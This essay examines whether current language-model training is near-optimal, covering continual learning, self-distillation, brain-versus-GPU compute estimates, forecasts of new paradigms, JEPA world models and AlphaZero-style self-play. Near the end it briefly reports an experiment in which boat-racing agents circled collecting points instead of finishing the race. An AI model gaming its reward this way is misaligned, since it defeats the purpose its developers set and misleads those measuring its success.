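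Developers also mix the two kinds of learning in practice. The K2 Team, for example, followed reinforcement learning with another round of demonstrations. When a developer trains a new model on solutions that an older one found through RLVR, the new model imitates solutions that people didn't write. Over several generations, imitation could pass on a growing stock of methods discovered through reinforcement learning.

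Byrnes is probably right about where most of a model's knowledge comes from, but RLVR could still contribute a lot to long tasks. His larger prediction is that a system that spends years creating new fields will need far more reinforcement learning than developers now add, which he thinks would also make it more ruthless. We can't yet tell from the mathematics of 2026 how much RLVR already contributes, because OpenAI hasn't released the model behind its results. A direct test would be to give the base version of such a model the same problems, Lean checker and amount of computation, and count how many of the proofs it finds.

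## Learning after training ends

All changes to a model's weights, including those from reinforcement learning, stop when its developer releases it. If the model struggles with a company's unusual filing system on Monday, it will struggle again on Friday unless its prompt contains something about Monday's work. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence. People do this all their lives, but researchers disagree about whether training language models with gradient descent could ever produce a system that does.

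### Learning from the prompt

A frozen model can improve only through the text it receives. The software around it can save short notes and put them at the start of each new conversation. It can also search a store of documents and add relevant passages to the prompt, which is called retrieval. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes such a setup for programming, where every new copy of Claude first reads a short file of notes that points to longer documentation.

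Notes and retrieval work because of in-context learning. In 2022 researchers led by Johannes von Oswald showed that attention can imitate a few steps of gradient descent. Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the task is to predict the number that goes with 3. A linear model y = wx that starts at w = 0 and takes one gradient step on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.2, gets w = 0.2 × (1×2 + 2×4) = 2 and predicts 6. An attention layer without the softmax can reach the same answer. It multiplies the query 3 by the keys 1 and 2, weights the values 2 and 4 by the results to get 3×2 + 6×4 = 30, and scales that by 0.2 to get 6. The layer's weights don't change, so what it learned from the pairs is lost once the prompt is gone.

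Some researchers think in-context learning mostly recalls patterns from pretraining. One way to make this precise is to treat it as approximate Bayesian inference:

P(rule | prompt) ∝ P(rule) · P(prompt | rule)

Pretraining determines P(rule), how plausible each rule is before the model reads the prompt, and the prompt then narrows these to the rules that fit it. If pretraining left out the right rule, no prompt can add it.

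Models can clearly take in new facts from a prompt. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani et al., 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. The model couldn't answer any of the questions from memory, but it got 91% completely right with the relevant Wikipedia article in the prompt. GPT-6 Astra also worked out the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games with its weights frozen. But these tasks only required the models to combine ideas already learned in training, such as earthquakes and mazes. It is much less clear that a prompt can teach a model a whole system of new ideas.

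### Byrnes's argument

In March 2026 Steven Byrnes argued that a model can't learn how to keep learning by imitating a system that keeps learning. One of his examples of real continual learning is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, which began with random weights and improved by playing against itself. Each improvement built on earlier ones, and the program found strategies nobody had shown it. Byrnes considers a person's growth over a 20-year career the same kind of learning, and keeping track of more information a much smaller achievement.

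Suppose someone trains a transformer to predict every move of a program that is learning the Atari game Breakout, then freezes the transformer's weights. To keep improving as the program would, the transformer must compute what millions of further weight changes would do to the program's network, using only its own temporary activations. Solomonoff induction could do this because its mixture of all programs includes the learner itself, but a transformer can only represent what fits into a forward pass, which is one run through its layers. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what millions of learning steps produce is to run them with code that changes the weights, in which case the learning comes from that code and not from imitation.

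He therefore expects a language model to be good at imitating someone who has just spent a month on category theory, but he doesn't expect it to imitate the years-long process of building a field that is absent from the training data.

Byrnes limits the claim carefully. It doesn't imply that language models are stupid or that they can't reach superintelligence. He allows that future models might reproduce what people can learn in a minute. The argument also doesn't cover a system that regularly retrains the model on its own work, because such a system does change the weights. (He doubts that a closed group of models could get useful new concepts into their weights this way, but he treats that as a separate question.)

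Some studies appear to be counterexamples. In "algorithm distillation", introduced in 2022, a transformer trains on records of reinforcement learning agents as they improve, and then seems to improve at tasks while its weights are frozen. Byrnes objects that the transformer may have copied the good strategies near the end of the records instead of learning how to learn. A fair test would cut the records off while the agents are still mediocre and see whether the transformer overtakes them. He found no such result in the papers he read. One commenter did get a small LSTM to continue a simple method for choosing among slot machines for 100 steps after training on 50. That method is far simpler than AlphaZero, since it only has to keep a count and an average for each machine.

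### Can notes replace new weights?

Other commenters replied that a model doesn't have to learn everything in one forward pass. It can write itself a lasting note, such as where to look first when a certain bug appears. Writing also lets it do more steps in sequence than it has layers. Within one pass, information only moves upwards, so the 64-layer K2 model can do at most 64 layers of work in sequence. But each token it writes goes back in at the bottom, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning allow 640,000 layers of work.

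Byrnes answers by imagining a model whose training data contains no linear algebra, nor anything that depends on it, but whose prompt contains several linear algebra textbooks. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. A student can learn the subject in weeks or months because her brain changes as she reads, and sentences that first made no sense become clear. The model starts every forward pass with the same weights, so any notes it writes are more text it can't follow. Byrnes predicts that it would fail to answer tricky questions or extend the subject, however much it wrote.

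One critic thinks reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, which might be far easier for it to use than any textbook. The model also keeps the keys and values it computed for earlier tokens, and these affect later tokens somewhat as new weights would. However, the early layers can use only the written tokens and what the early layers computed for them. A token from K2's vocabulary carries at most 18 bits, while the vector that produces it has 5,120 numbers. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so it is unclear how much this bottleneck matters. The same critic doubts that automating AI research would require inventing anything as deep as linear algebra, since the relevant fields already have well-developed concepts.

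*Prosaic Continual Learning* makes a more practical case for notes. Suppose a model has a context window of a million tokens and keeps half of it free for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, the notes fill the other half in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model that can shorten the notes and carry on. The essay suggests rewarding a model for notes that help later copies of itself and penalizing length, but this is an untested sketch.

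Experiments with small models give mixed results. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) used several methods to teach Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, three unrelated tasks in a row. One method, GEPA, repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions. It raised accuracy on financial questions by almost 40 points, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the next task, biology. Notes did better in an email program, where an accumulated playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on chains of three linked tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%.

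Organising the instructions better may prevent much of the forgetting. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) evolves a repertoire of prompts instead of a single one. After three tasks, its best setting lost 0.3 points on its measure of earlier skills, compared with 11.8 for GEPA and 8.3 for GRPO, which changes the weights. It learned the last task almost as well as GRPO did.

### Why new training damages old skills

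An alternative to notes is to keep training the model after release. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new makes a network worse at things it could already do.

A tiny model that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has learned to answer 2 for the input (1, 1), with both weights at 1. It is then trained on a single new example, where the input (1, 0) should give 3. Only w₁ affects this answer, so gradient descent raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The model now gets the new example right but answers 4 for (1, 1). It could have fitted both examples with weights of 3 and −1, but training on the new example alone could not change w₂.

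More generally, a small step on new data changes the loss on old data by about

−η · (g_old · g_new)

where η is the learning rate and the g's are the gradients on old and new data. If the gradients point in conflicting directions, their product is negative and the old loss rises. Pretraining mixes many kinds of text in each batch, so every step takes account of all of them. A developer can mix old data into later training too, but this makes each update more expensive.

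### Self-distillation

Shenfeld and colleagues reduce forgetting by keeping the model's behaviour close to what it was. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls it towards the wording and format of someone else's answers. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the model writes its own answer y to a question x. A teacher, which is a copy of the same model, sees the question together with a demonstration c and gives its own probabilities for each token of that answer. Training moves the model towards the teacher by reducing

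average over the model's answers of log [π(y|x) / π(y|x, c)]

In practice, averaging over the teacher's probabilities for each token worked better. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42% of the tasks alone and 100% with a demonstration, so it had a lot to learn from the teacher. The teacher's behaviour was also about half as far from the original model's as a conventionally fine-tuned model's was.

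The team used the questions about natural disasters to test whether each method could put new facts into the weights:

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Frozen weights, right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

An indirect question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025. The poor result in the top row suggests that next-token prediction is a bad way to learn from a small amount of text, at least when the model sees each fact in only a few wordings.

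When Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model three skills in a row, SDFT preserved the earlier skills while ordinary fine-tuning lost much of them. SDFT depends on in-context learning, so it works better in larger models. On science questions, it scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion parameters, but 4 points higher in one with 7 billion and 7 points higher in one with 14 billion. SDFT needs about 2.5 times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning and doesn't prevent all forgetting.

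A related method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), shows feedback or a correct solution to the teacher. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained models on a single programming task and reported 48.8% for SDPO and 41.2% for GRPO, with slightly better scores on other tasks too. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in sequence. SDPO first raised the mathematics score from 32.7% to 56.4%, well above GRPO's 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4% and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

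Wang and colleagues blame the density of the training signal. GRPO gives each answer a single score, so the model can keep its usual way of writing. SDPO corrects every token, so it also trains in habits of layout and phrasing that are unrelated to success. These changes add up from task to task. In one version, which kept updating the teacher with the student's changes, the model's scores fell to near zero after the third task.

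This doesn't refute SDFT, which Wang and colleagues didn't test. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't compare SDFT with GRPO over a sequence of tasks. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) proves under its own assumptions that self-distillation preserves a model's ability to produce correct answers to earlier tasks. *iSDFT* (2026) is more cautious, because SDFT always trains the model to match its teacher fully, which favours new learning over retention.

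A continual learner must also replace outdated facts. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested this with changes between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. Training with a variant of SDFT that uses the model from the previous stage as teacher lowered the score on facts that had not changed from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO adapted better on this task, but it did badly at predicting share prices, where the reward was noisy.

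### Weights that change during use

Test-time training updates a model's weights as part of its normal operation. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), the model takes gradient steps on next-token prediction as it reads, which compresses the text into some of its weights. An earlier training stage chooses starting weights from which these steps work well. In tests with 3-billion-parameter models, the method had a lower loss than full attention at a context length of 128,000 tokens and ran 2.7 times as fast.

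Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) treats a network as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. In its model, Hope, some blocks of weights update often and others rarely, so the slower blocks can keep older knowledge. Google trained versions with around a billion parameters. The tests included finding items in long texts and answering questions about medical records and scientific papers.

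Both methods are far from frontier scale, and 128,000 tokens is only somewhat longer than the first Harry Potter book. Success at that length is weak evidence of an ability to learn from years of experience. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a related method that resets its weights after every input barely improved on new tasks.

### An addition or a replacement?

So far, it looks like developers could add the missing ability to the current training method. SDFT starts from an ordinary pretrained transformer and uses gradient descent, and test-time training keeps both gradient descent and next-token prediction. Byrnes's argument doesn't rule out these methods, since they change the weights. For most jobs that rely on established ideas, good notes and occasional retraining may be enough. Safety testing gets harder when a model keeps changing. But nobody has shown a model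 going through many rounds of such weight updates, each building on concepts the model worked out in the previous round.

A version of the linear algebra experiment could test this. Researchers would train a model on data that excludes linear algebra, then give two copies of it textbooks and problems. One copy would keep its weights frozen but could write unlimited notes. The other would repeatedly study, attempt problems and update its weights by self-distillation. Researchers would also pretrain a similar model with linear algebra left in, then test all three on questions that go beyond the textbooks.

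If the frozen copy matched the comparison model, notes would be enough. If only the updating copy matched it, and kept its old skills, continual learning would be an addition to the existing training recipe. If the updating copy stalled after a few rounds, even with much more compute and better-chosen problems, the network would be capable of handling the subject but unable to learn it from a few books. That would be a good reason to look for a different learning method.

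## The argument from the human brain

A person can learn linear algebra from a few books, so at least one learning method that can do this exists. Steven Byrnes infers that the recipe is far from the best way to build intelligence. He set out the argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), an essay about how suddenly superhuman AI might arrive. It has four premises:

1. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm repeated in about 100 million similar units. Its connections start out nearly random.
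2. The design of the whole brain fits in the genome, which is small.
3. That one design invented farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah.
4. Language models lack whatever makes this possible.

Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet. He guesses that an AI built on it could train from scratch to human level on something like one gaming GPU, with a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022.

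He illustrates the fourth premise in the essay but doesn't argue for it. His example is that groups of people can found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue, while current AIs can't do so without human help. He expects no amount of scaling or post-training to change this. Even if he is wrong and language models can eventually do everything people do, part of the argument still holds, because the brain might do it with far less data and computation.

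### The compute in a lifetime

To compare the two, we need an estimate of how much computing a brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and tried several methods. The method he trusts most is to count the signals between neurons. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons), and each carries a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. If a computer needs 1 to 100 arithmetic operations to reproduce the effect of one signal, matching the brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

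Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 operations a second a brain does about 10^24 operations by age 30. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, the most of any training run it lists.

| Brain's operations per second | Total over 30 years | Grok 4's training compute compared with the brain's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^13 (low end of Carlsmith's range) | 10^22 | 50,000 times as much |
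| 10^14 | 10^23 | 5,000 times as much |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 500 times as much |
| 10^17 (high end) | 10^26 | 5 times as much |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 2,000 times less |

The brain used less compute than Grok 4's training across Carlsmith's main range, but its advantage could be anywhere from 5× to 50,000×. The two would be equal if the brain performed 5 × 10^17 operations a second, just above that range. Epoch AI also warns that its figure for Grok 4 relies on vague company statements.

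Since Grok 4 knows far more than any person, a smaller model makes a better comparison. By the 6ND rule, training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 operations. A brain running at 10^15 operations a second performs that many by about age 19. Few 19-year-olds could match Chinchilla's exam scores, but nobody could have expected Chinchilla to learn a job as a 19-year-old would. So about the same compute produced two learners with different strengths, and the brain's advantage depends on which strengths we care about.

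Ordinary refinement might also close a 500-fold gap in efficiency. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every six to eight months, that would take about five years. If efficiency improves by only 30% a year, the rate Byrnes allows for the core learning algorithm, it would take 24 years.

### From a data centre to a gaming PC

Byrnes's claim about a single GPU needs a lower estimate than Carlsmith's. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he argues for 10^14 synapses and about one operation per signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second. He would then cut this by perhaps another factor of 100, "without justification", he says, because simulating a machine's parts takes much more computation than running the same program directly. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to imitate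 it perfectly in software struggled to reach full speed on a PC with a thousand times that clock rate, though rougher imitations had run well on the 25-megahertz PCs of the 1990s.

The GPU Byrnes has in mind, an RTX 4090, does about 8.3 × 10^13 operations a second. If the brain does 10^14 operations a second, the GPU would need 36 years to get through 30 years of learning. With the hundredfold cut, it would need about four months. The single-GPU claim therefore depends heavily on that cut, which Byrnes doesn't defend. GPUs also reach their full speed only on dense matrix multiplication, while few of a brain's synapses are active at any moment.

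The claim about a thousandth of the compute is less extreme. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10^22. Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s, the data-centre chips used for Grok 4. At the speed implied by Epoch AI's figures, ten of them would do that many operations in about six weeks.

Memory could be a tighter limit than speed. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information. In 2024 he raised this to 100 gigabytes, more than a gaming card can hold, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Jacob Cannell, who writes about the efficiency of brains and computers, argued that training would take around 1,000 GPUs because of memory alone. That would rule out a gaming PC, but the brain would still have an advantage over current methods, because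 1,000 H100s would have needed 28 years to train Grok 4.

### What evolution contributed

These calculations count only one lifetime, but evolution had already shaped brains for hundreds of millions of years. If that was the brain's pretraining, we should add the computation done by all the animals that lived during that time, and the brain's advantage would disappear.

The size of the genome limits how much information evolution can have passed on. The genome has about 3 billion letters with four possible values each, so it holds at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. As Byrnes points out, its roughly 25,000 genes also have to specify the rest of the body, including hair follicles. The weights of the 32-billion-parameter K2 model take up 64 gigabytes, over 80 times as much as the genome. So a newborn can't have inherited anything like the contents of a pretrained model.

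But 750 megabytes is plenty of room for a learning algorithm. The code that defines and trains a small transformer takes up less than a megabyte, excluding general-purpose libraries. The genome could also specify many specialised circuits and inborn preferences about what to learn first. Even a short design can be very hard to find. A 20-digit combination fits on one line, but someone trying one combination a second could take longer than the age of the universe to find it. So although the genome argument shows that evolution passed on little knowledge, researchers could still find it hard to rediscover what evolution did pass on.

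Byrnes accepts that evolution tuned the brain's wiring and learning settings. He thinks a small team could get these right with some trial and error, though this is a guess. He compares evolution to the research that produced the transformer, and nobody counts decades of researchers' experiments as part of Grok 4's training compute. This seems fairer than comparing evolution to a training run, especially for skills as recent as mathematics and programming.

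### Are people good at learning everything?

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now heads Convergent Research, told Transformer that people may not be better at learning in general, only at "learning the things that are relevant in the human world". People have inborn biases that help them recognise faces and deal with each other, but these may not help an AI predict how a protein folds.

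Byrnes meant his third premise to answer this, since evolution can't have prepared people specifically for rockets. But people also shaped the subjects they learn. They chose the notation and rewrote the textbooks until students could follow them, so mathematics as taught suits human learners.

The third premise also counts what billions of people achieved together over thousands of years as the brain's achievement, while the compute estimate covers only one person's life. At 10^15 operations a second each, eight billion people do as much computing every minute as Grok 4's whole training run took. A fair test has to compare one person with one model, both starting from what civilisation already knows. A graduate student still does well in that test, because she can reach the edge of a field after reading a tiny fraction of the text used to train a language model.

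Byrnes also points to deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to learn from and created one, Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model trained without any grammatical text wouldn't do that. One commenter replied that small networks trained together from scratch have developed simple symbols with shared meanings. These are a long way from a language, but they suggest that part of the difference comes from the training objective, since training only on text prediction doesn't reward a network for inventing a way to communicate.

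### Has machine learning already found the brain's method?

Cannell thinks the history of evolution is evidence against the existence of a much better algorithm. Several unrelated groups of animals evolved similar general-purpose learning networks, which suggests to him that evolution searched widely and that these networks are about as good as possible. He also thinks an undiscovered better algorithm becomes less likely as researchers try more designs, though he doubts that transformers are on the final scaling curve.

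This is weak evidence about what is possible on a chip. All those animals had to build their brains from slow neurons, and a human brain has to run on 20 watts and fit through the birth canal. Even if Cannell is right, his argument shows only that brains are close to the limit. Byrnes more or less agrees that they are. Leaving aside any gain from different hardware, he thinks a better design might save a factor of two by omitting things like the sense of smell. Cannell's argument supports the recipe only if the recipe learns in much the same way as a brain.

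Beren Millidge, who has worked on both neuroscience and machine learning, thinks machine learning has already discovered much of how the cortex works. Byrnes disagrees, because nobody can yet explain how the cortex works. There are dozens of contradictory theories about what its layers do, and the simulations based on them are toy models. If one of the theories were correct and complete, someone could turn it into a program that does what the cortex does.

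However, Millidge could be right even if all those theories are wrong. Neurons can't compute gradients the way a training program does, so the brain might use a familiar method in a form we don't recognise. A commenter who had modelled the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select actions, suggested that the cortex does roughly the same kind of thing as a transformer. He thought language models mainly lack an equivalent of the brain regions beneath the cortex. If so, the brain is evidence that the current approach needs an addition, but its core could stay.

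That would still leave the difference in data unexplained. Some of that difference may come from size. A brain has about a million synapses for every word a child hears while growing up, whereas even a Slowrun model has only 18 parameters per token. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* describes an argument from the researcher Carl Shulman that a network as large as the brain would ideally train for millions of years, by something like the Chinchilla rule, but that no animal lives that long. On this view, the brain is an oversized network trained on very little data. Gradient descent also gets more out of a text when the network is larger, but the savings that Kim and colleagues measured were about fivefold, which is tiny compared with the gap between models and children. Byrnes doubts that size explains most of the difference, partly because he thinks the brain's real storage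 capacity is much smaller than its number of synapses suggests.

### Why hasn't anyone found it?

A far better method would make so much money that we might expect someone to have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that such oversights are rare, but says that wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin could have been invented much earlier. His 2025 essay also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize. He suggests that the proof might be hard to find and still turn out to be elegant.

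The 2026 proof supports the first half of this, since a valuable result went unproved for 167 years. But the proof is far too long to be a simple idea that everyone had missed, although someone may find a shorter one.

The cost of experiments also affects how much we can infer from the fact that nobody has found a better algorithm. At the prices Epoch AI used for Grok 4, 10^24 operations cost about a million dollars. Few people could have afforded that much compute before the 2020s, so earlier failures to build human-level AI are weak evidence about whether a better algorithm exists. But if a lifetime of learning takes only 10^22 operations, the price is about $10,000. Many university groups could have tested such an algorithm years ago, so their failure to find one is stronger evidence that none exists. This objection therefore gets harder for Byrnes to answer as his estimate of the brain's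 compute falls.

A commenter on the essay raised a different objection: before anyone has the complete method, we should expect someone to find a worse version, run it on a large cluster and combine it with language models, so that we see gradual improvement instead of a sudden discovery. Byrnes thinks a partial version would attract little notice, because a system that learns without imitating people has to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, and looks useless until it can do something language models can't. The commenter replied that developers can add imitation to almost any method, and that chess and Go programs took years to pass through the range of human skill. Gradual improvement seems more likely. But the objection is about how suddenly a better method would arrive, and a lack of early signs is only modest evidence that no such method exists.

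Others expect language models to find the new method before people do. Byrnes thinks they will help with the research only as much as search engines and programming libraries do. That estimate looks too low, since Claude supplied key steps in the Riemann proof. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* also reported in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling about every month. But heavy use doesn't show that the models can discover a new learning algorithm. Researchers may need a large training run to find out whether such an algorithm works, whereas Lean can check a step in a proof immediately.

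Byrnes adds that he doesn't much care who finds the better method, because he is worried about what happens afterwards. Who finds it also makes little difference to whether gradient descent on language modelling is near-optimal. If a language model discovered a method that needed a thousandth of the compute, the recipe that built the model would still be far from the best.

### The odds of another transformer

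Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried to estimate how soon a new method might arrive in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb under which things that have lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. If something has lasted a years, the chance that it lasts at least t more is

a / (a + t)

The formula assumes that we are looking at a random moment in the thing's lifetime. The thing will last at least t more years only if the a years so far are at most a/(a + t) of that lifetime, and the probability of that at a random moment is a/(a + t).

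The transformer is nine years old, so the chance that three more years pass without an equally large advance is 9/(9 + 3), or 75%. That leaves a 25% chance of such an advance in that time. Alexander's arithmetic is right, but the answer depends on which past advance we choose for comparison. The dates below are his.

| Most recent advance of similar size | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
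| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years |

Byrnes expects a new learning algorithm rather than a new network design trained by gradient descent, so the last row may be the closest match. In 2025 he guessed "probably 5 to 25 years". Lindy's law gives that window a probability of 22% if we start from 1967 and 38% if we start from 2017. Byrnes is therefore relying mainly on his sense of how far research has come, and not only on the track record.

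Lindy's law also leaves out how much research is done each year. If research effort doubled every three years, the field would add another third to all the work done since 2017 in about 13 months, so the 25% point would come sooner. Alexander thinks that growth in the number of researchers usually makes up for ideas getting harder to find, which keeps advances coming at a fairly steady rate. But he expects the current growth to be fast enough to bring advances sooner than Lindy's law predicts. He also thinks a new method would spread faster than the transformer did. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to scale up, and the data centres now exist.

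The estimate's largest weakness is that it covers any advance of a given size, including those that bring AI no closer to the way people learn. The transformer was an advance of that size, but models built on it still learn by gradient descent and need far more text than a child does.

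## Designs meant to replace the recipe

Several groups are trying to change more of the recipe than the transformer did. After leaving Meta, Yann LeCun founded AMI Labs to build models that predict abstract descriptions of the world instead of words. David Silver, formerly of DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build agents that learn from their own experience without human data. Other researchers run a tiny network repeatedly on the same problem, or search for short programs. Most of these designs still learn by gradient descent, so they are alternatives to language modelling more than to gradient descent. None has matched a leading language model across a broad range of tasks.

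### Predicting representations instead of pixels

A model that predicts video pixel by pixel has to account for a lot of unpredictable detail. In a clip of a ball rolling across a windy lawn, the ball's path is easy to predict, but most of the loss comes from the flickering grass, which is hard to predict and fills most of the picture. LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), from 2022, instead predicts a representation, a list of numbers that an encoder network computes from the picture.

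In training, the encoder f turns the visible part of a clip, x, and the missing part, y, into two such lists. A predictor g tries to get from the first to the second, and gradient descent reduces the distance

‖g(f(x), a) − f(y)‖

Here, a is extra information, such as the action a robot took between x and y. Because the encoder learns too, it can leave out the grass and keep the ball, which makes f(y) easier to predict.

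But f can also drop all the information in a clip. If it gives every clip the same list of numbers, the predictor is always right and the representation is useless. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, calls preventing this "collapse" one of the central challenges in training JEPA models. Language models don't have this problem, because the text fixes what they must predict. JEPA designers add safeguards, such as penalizing representations that vary too little or computing f(y) with a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

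The best-known JEPA model is Meta's V-JEPA 2, which trained on over a million hours of internet video. It outputs representations, so researchers train small extra networks to read answers from them. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2 recognised motions in short clips with 77.3% accuracy this way. On kitchen videos, the model's five best guesses included the cook's next action about 40% of the time.

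The robot experiment is more impressive. The team trained the model further on less than 62 hours of robot video, so that it could predict the effect of an arm's movements. To carry out a task, a planner tries many sequences of movements inside the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the representation of a goal picture. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that robot arms controlled this way could pick up and move objects in places the model had never seen. Sixty-two hours is very little practice, but the model had already trained on a million hours of video, or about 170 years of waking life, so JEPA too needs far more experience than a child.

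The nearest thing to a direct comparison with a language model comes from VL-JEPA, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and video. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that it does as well as the best 2-billion-parameter vision-language models with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations, a useful saving at a small scale. V-JEPA 2 can also answer questions about video, but only after researchers use its encoder to train a language model, so in that role it adds to the recipe.

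*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in which a short representation loses information but takes fewer examples to learn. In the paper's experiments, predicting representations was more robust than predicting raw input when the observations were unpredictable or the planning was difficult. This suggests JEPA has most to offer in video, where much of the detail is unpredictable. Text has much less of this detail, because a person who writes "the ball rolled across the lawn" has already left out how each blade of grass moved.

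AMI Labs has published little that would test LeCun's larger claims. LeMagIT noted that it had no product or research result in its own name when it announced its funding in March 2026. In September its head of world models said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. *LeWorldModel* does show that a 15-million-parameter JEPA trained on one GPU can compete with much larger world models on simple control tasks and plan up to 48 times faster.

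Other companies use "world model" to mean something much closer to the current recipe. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a transformer that takes in text, images, video and 3D scenes and generates what comes next. World Labs says the model performs better with more training compute. If such a model becomes the best simulator of the physical world, the recipe will have changed little except for its emphasis on text.

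### Learning from experience alone

DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, starts with the rules of a board game and a network with random weights. The network takes in a position and gives a probability p for each legal move, as well as a guess v at the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, a search looks ahead along hundreds of lines. It spends most of its tries on moves that the network rates highly or that have worked well so far. The share of tries each move gets, π, is usually a better guide than p. After a game with result r, training reduces

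(r − v)² − Σ π · ln p

apart from a term that keeps the weights small. The second part is the penalty from next-token prediction, with the search in place of a human writer. If the network gave a strong move 10% and the search spent 60% of its tries on it, training pushes the network towards 60%, and the next search starts from a better guess.

This largely solves the shortage of information in RLVR. The result of a game still provides at most one or two bits, but the search also supplies a detailed target for every move. In a 2018 paper, DeepMind reported that AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish and lost 6. The small transformers in *Transcendence* learned from human games and reached a rating of about 1,500, ordinary club strength. They were never meant to be strong, so the comparison is stronger evidence for the value of search and self-play than for the limits of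 language models.

Games are unusually well suited to this method. A computer can use the rules to work out the exact consequences of any move in microseconds. Nobody has to judge who won, and a player who loses can start again. Self-play also provides an equally strong opponent at every stage, so neither side wins all the time and the results stay informative.

Most work has none of these advantages. AlphaZero played 44 million games while learning chess. If launching a product takes three months, 44 million consecutive launches would take 11 million years, and someone would still have to decide what counts as success. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learned to predict the consequences of its moves without being given the rules, but it still needed a game it could play millions of times and a score at the end. A score can also reward the wrong behavior. In an OpenAI experiment described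 in Transformer, agents in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, addressed this in their April 2025 paper "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They expect agents to learn continuously over months or years and to plan with a world model, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. They suggest using measurements from the world as rewards. An agent that helps somebody get fit might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken. This gives the agent a reward in areas where no program can check an answer, but the measurements arrive slowly and depend on many things besides the agent's advice.

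Silver thinks that language models are fundamentally limited because they rely on human knowledge. In 2026, models that started from human text helped prove mathematical results that nobody knew, which weakens that claim. Starting from text also makes the first successes common enough to reinforce, which is a large practical advantage. In a board game, a random network can first succeed by beating an equally bad copy of itself, but there is no such opponent in law or chemistry. To train a system in those fields without text, a designer would need to build a long series of environments that start out extremely easy.

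Ineffable Intelligence, which has no product yet, intends to use the methods behind DeepMind's game programs, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. FrenchWeb's *Reinforcement learning vs LLM, INEFFABLE INTELLIGENCE lève 937 millions d’euros* lists three unsolved problems for the approach: building rich enough environments, paying for exploration, and keeping learning stable at large scale.

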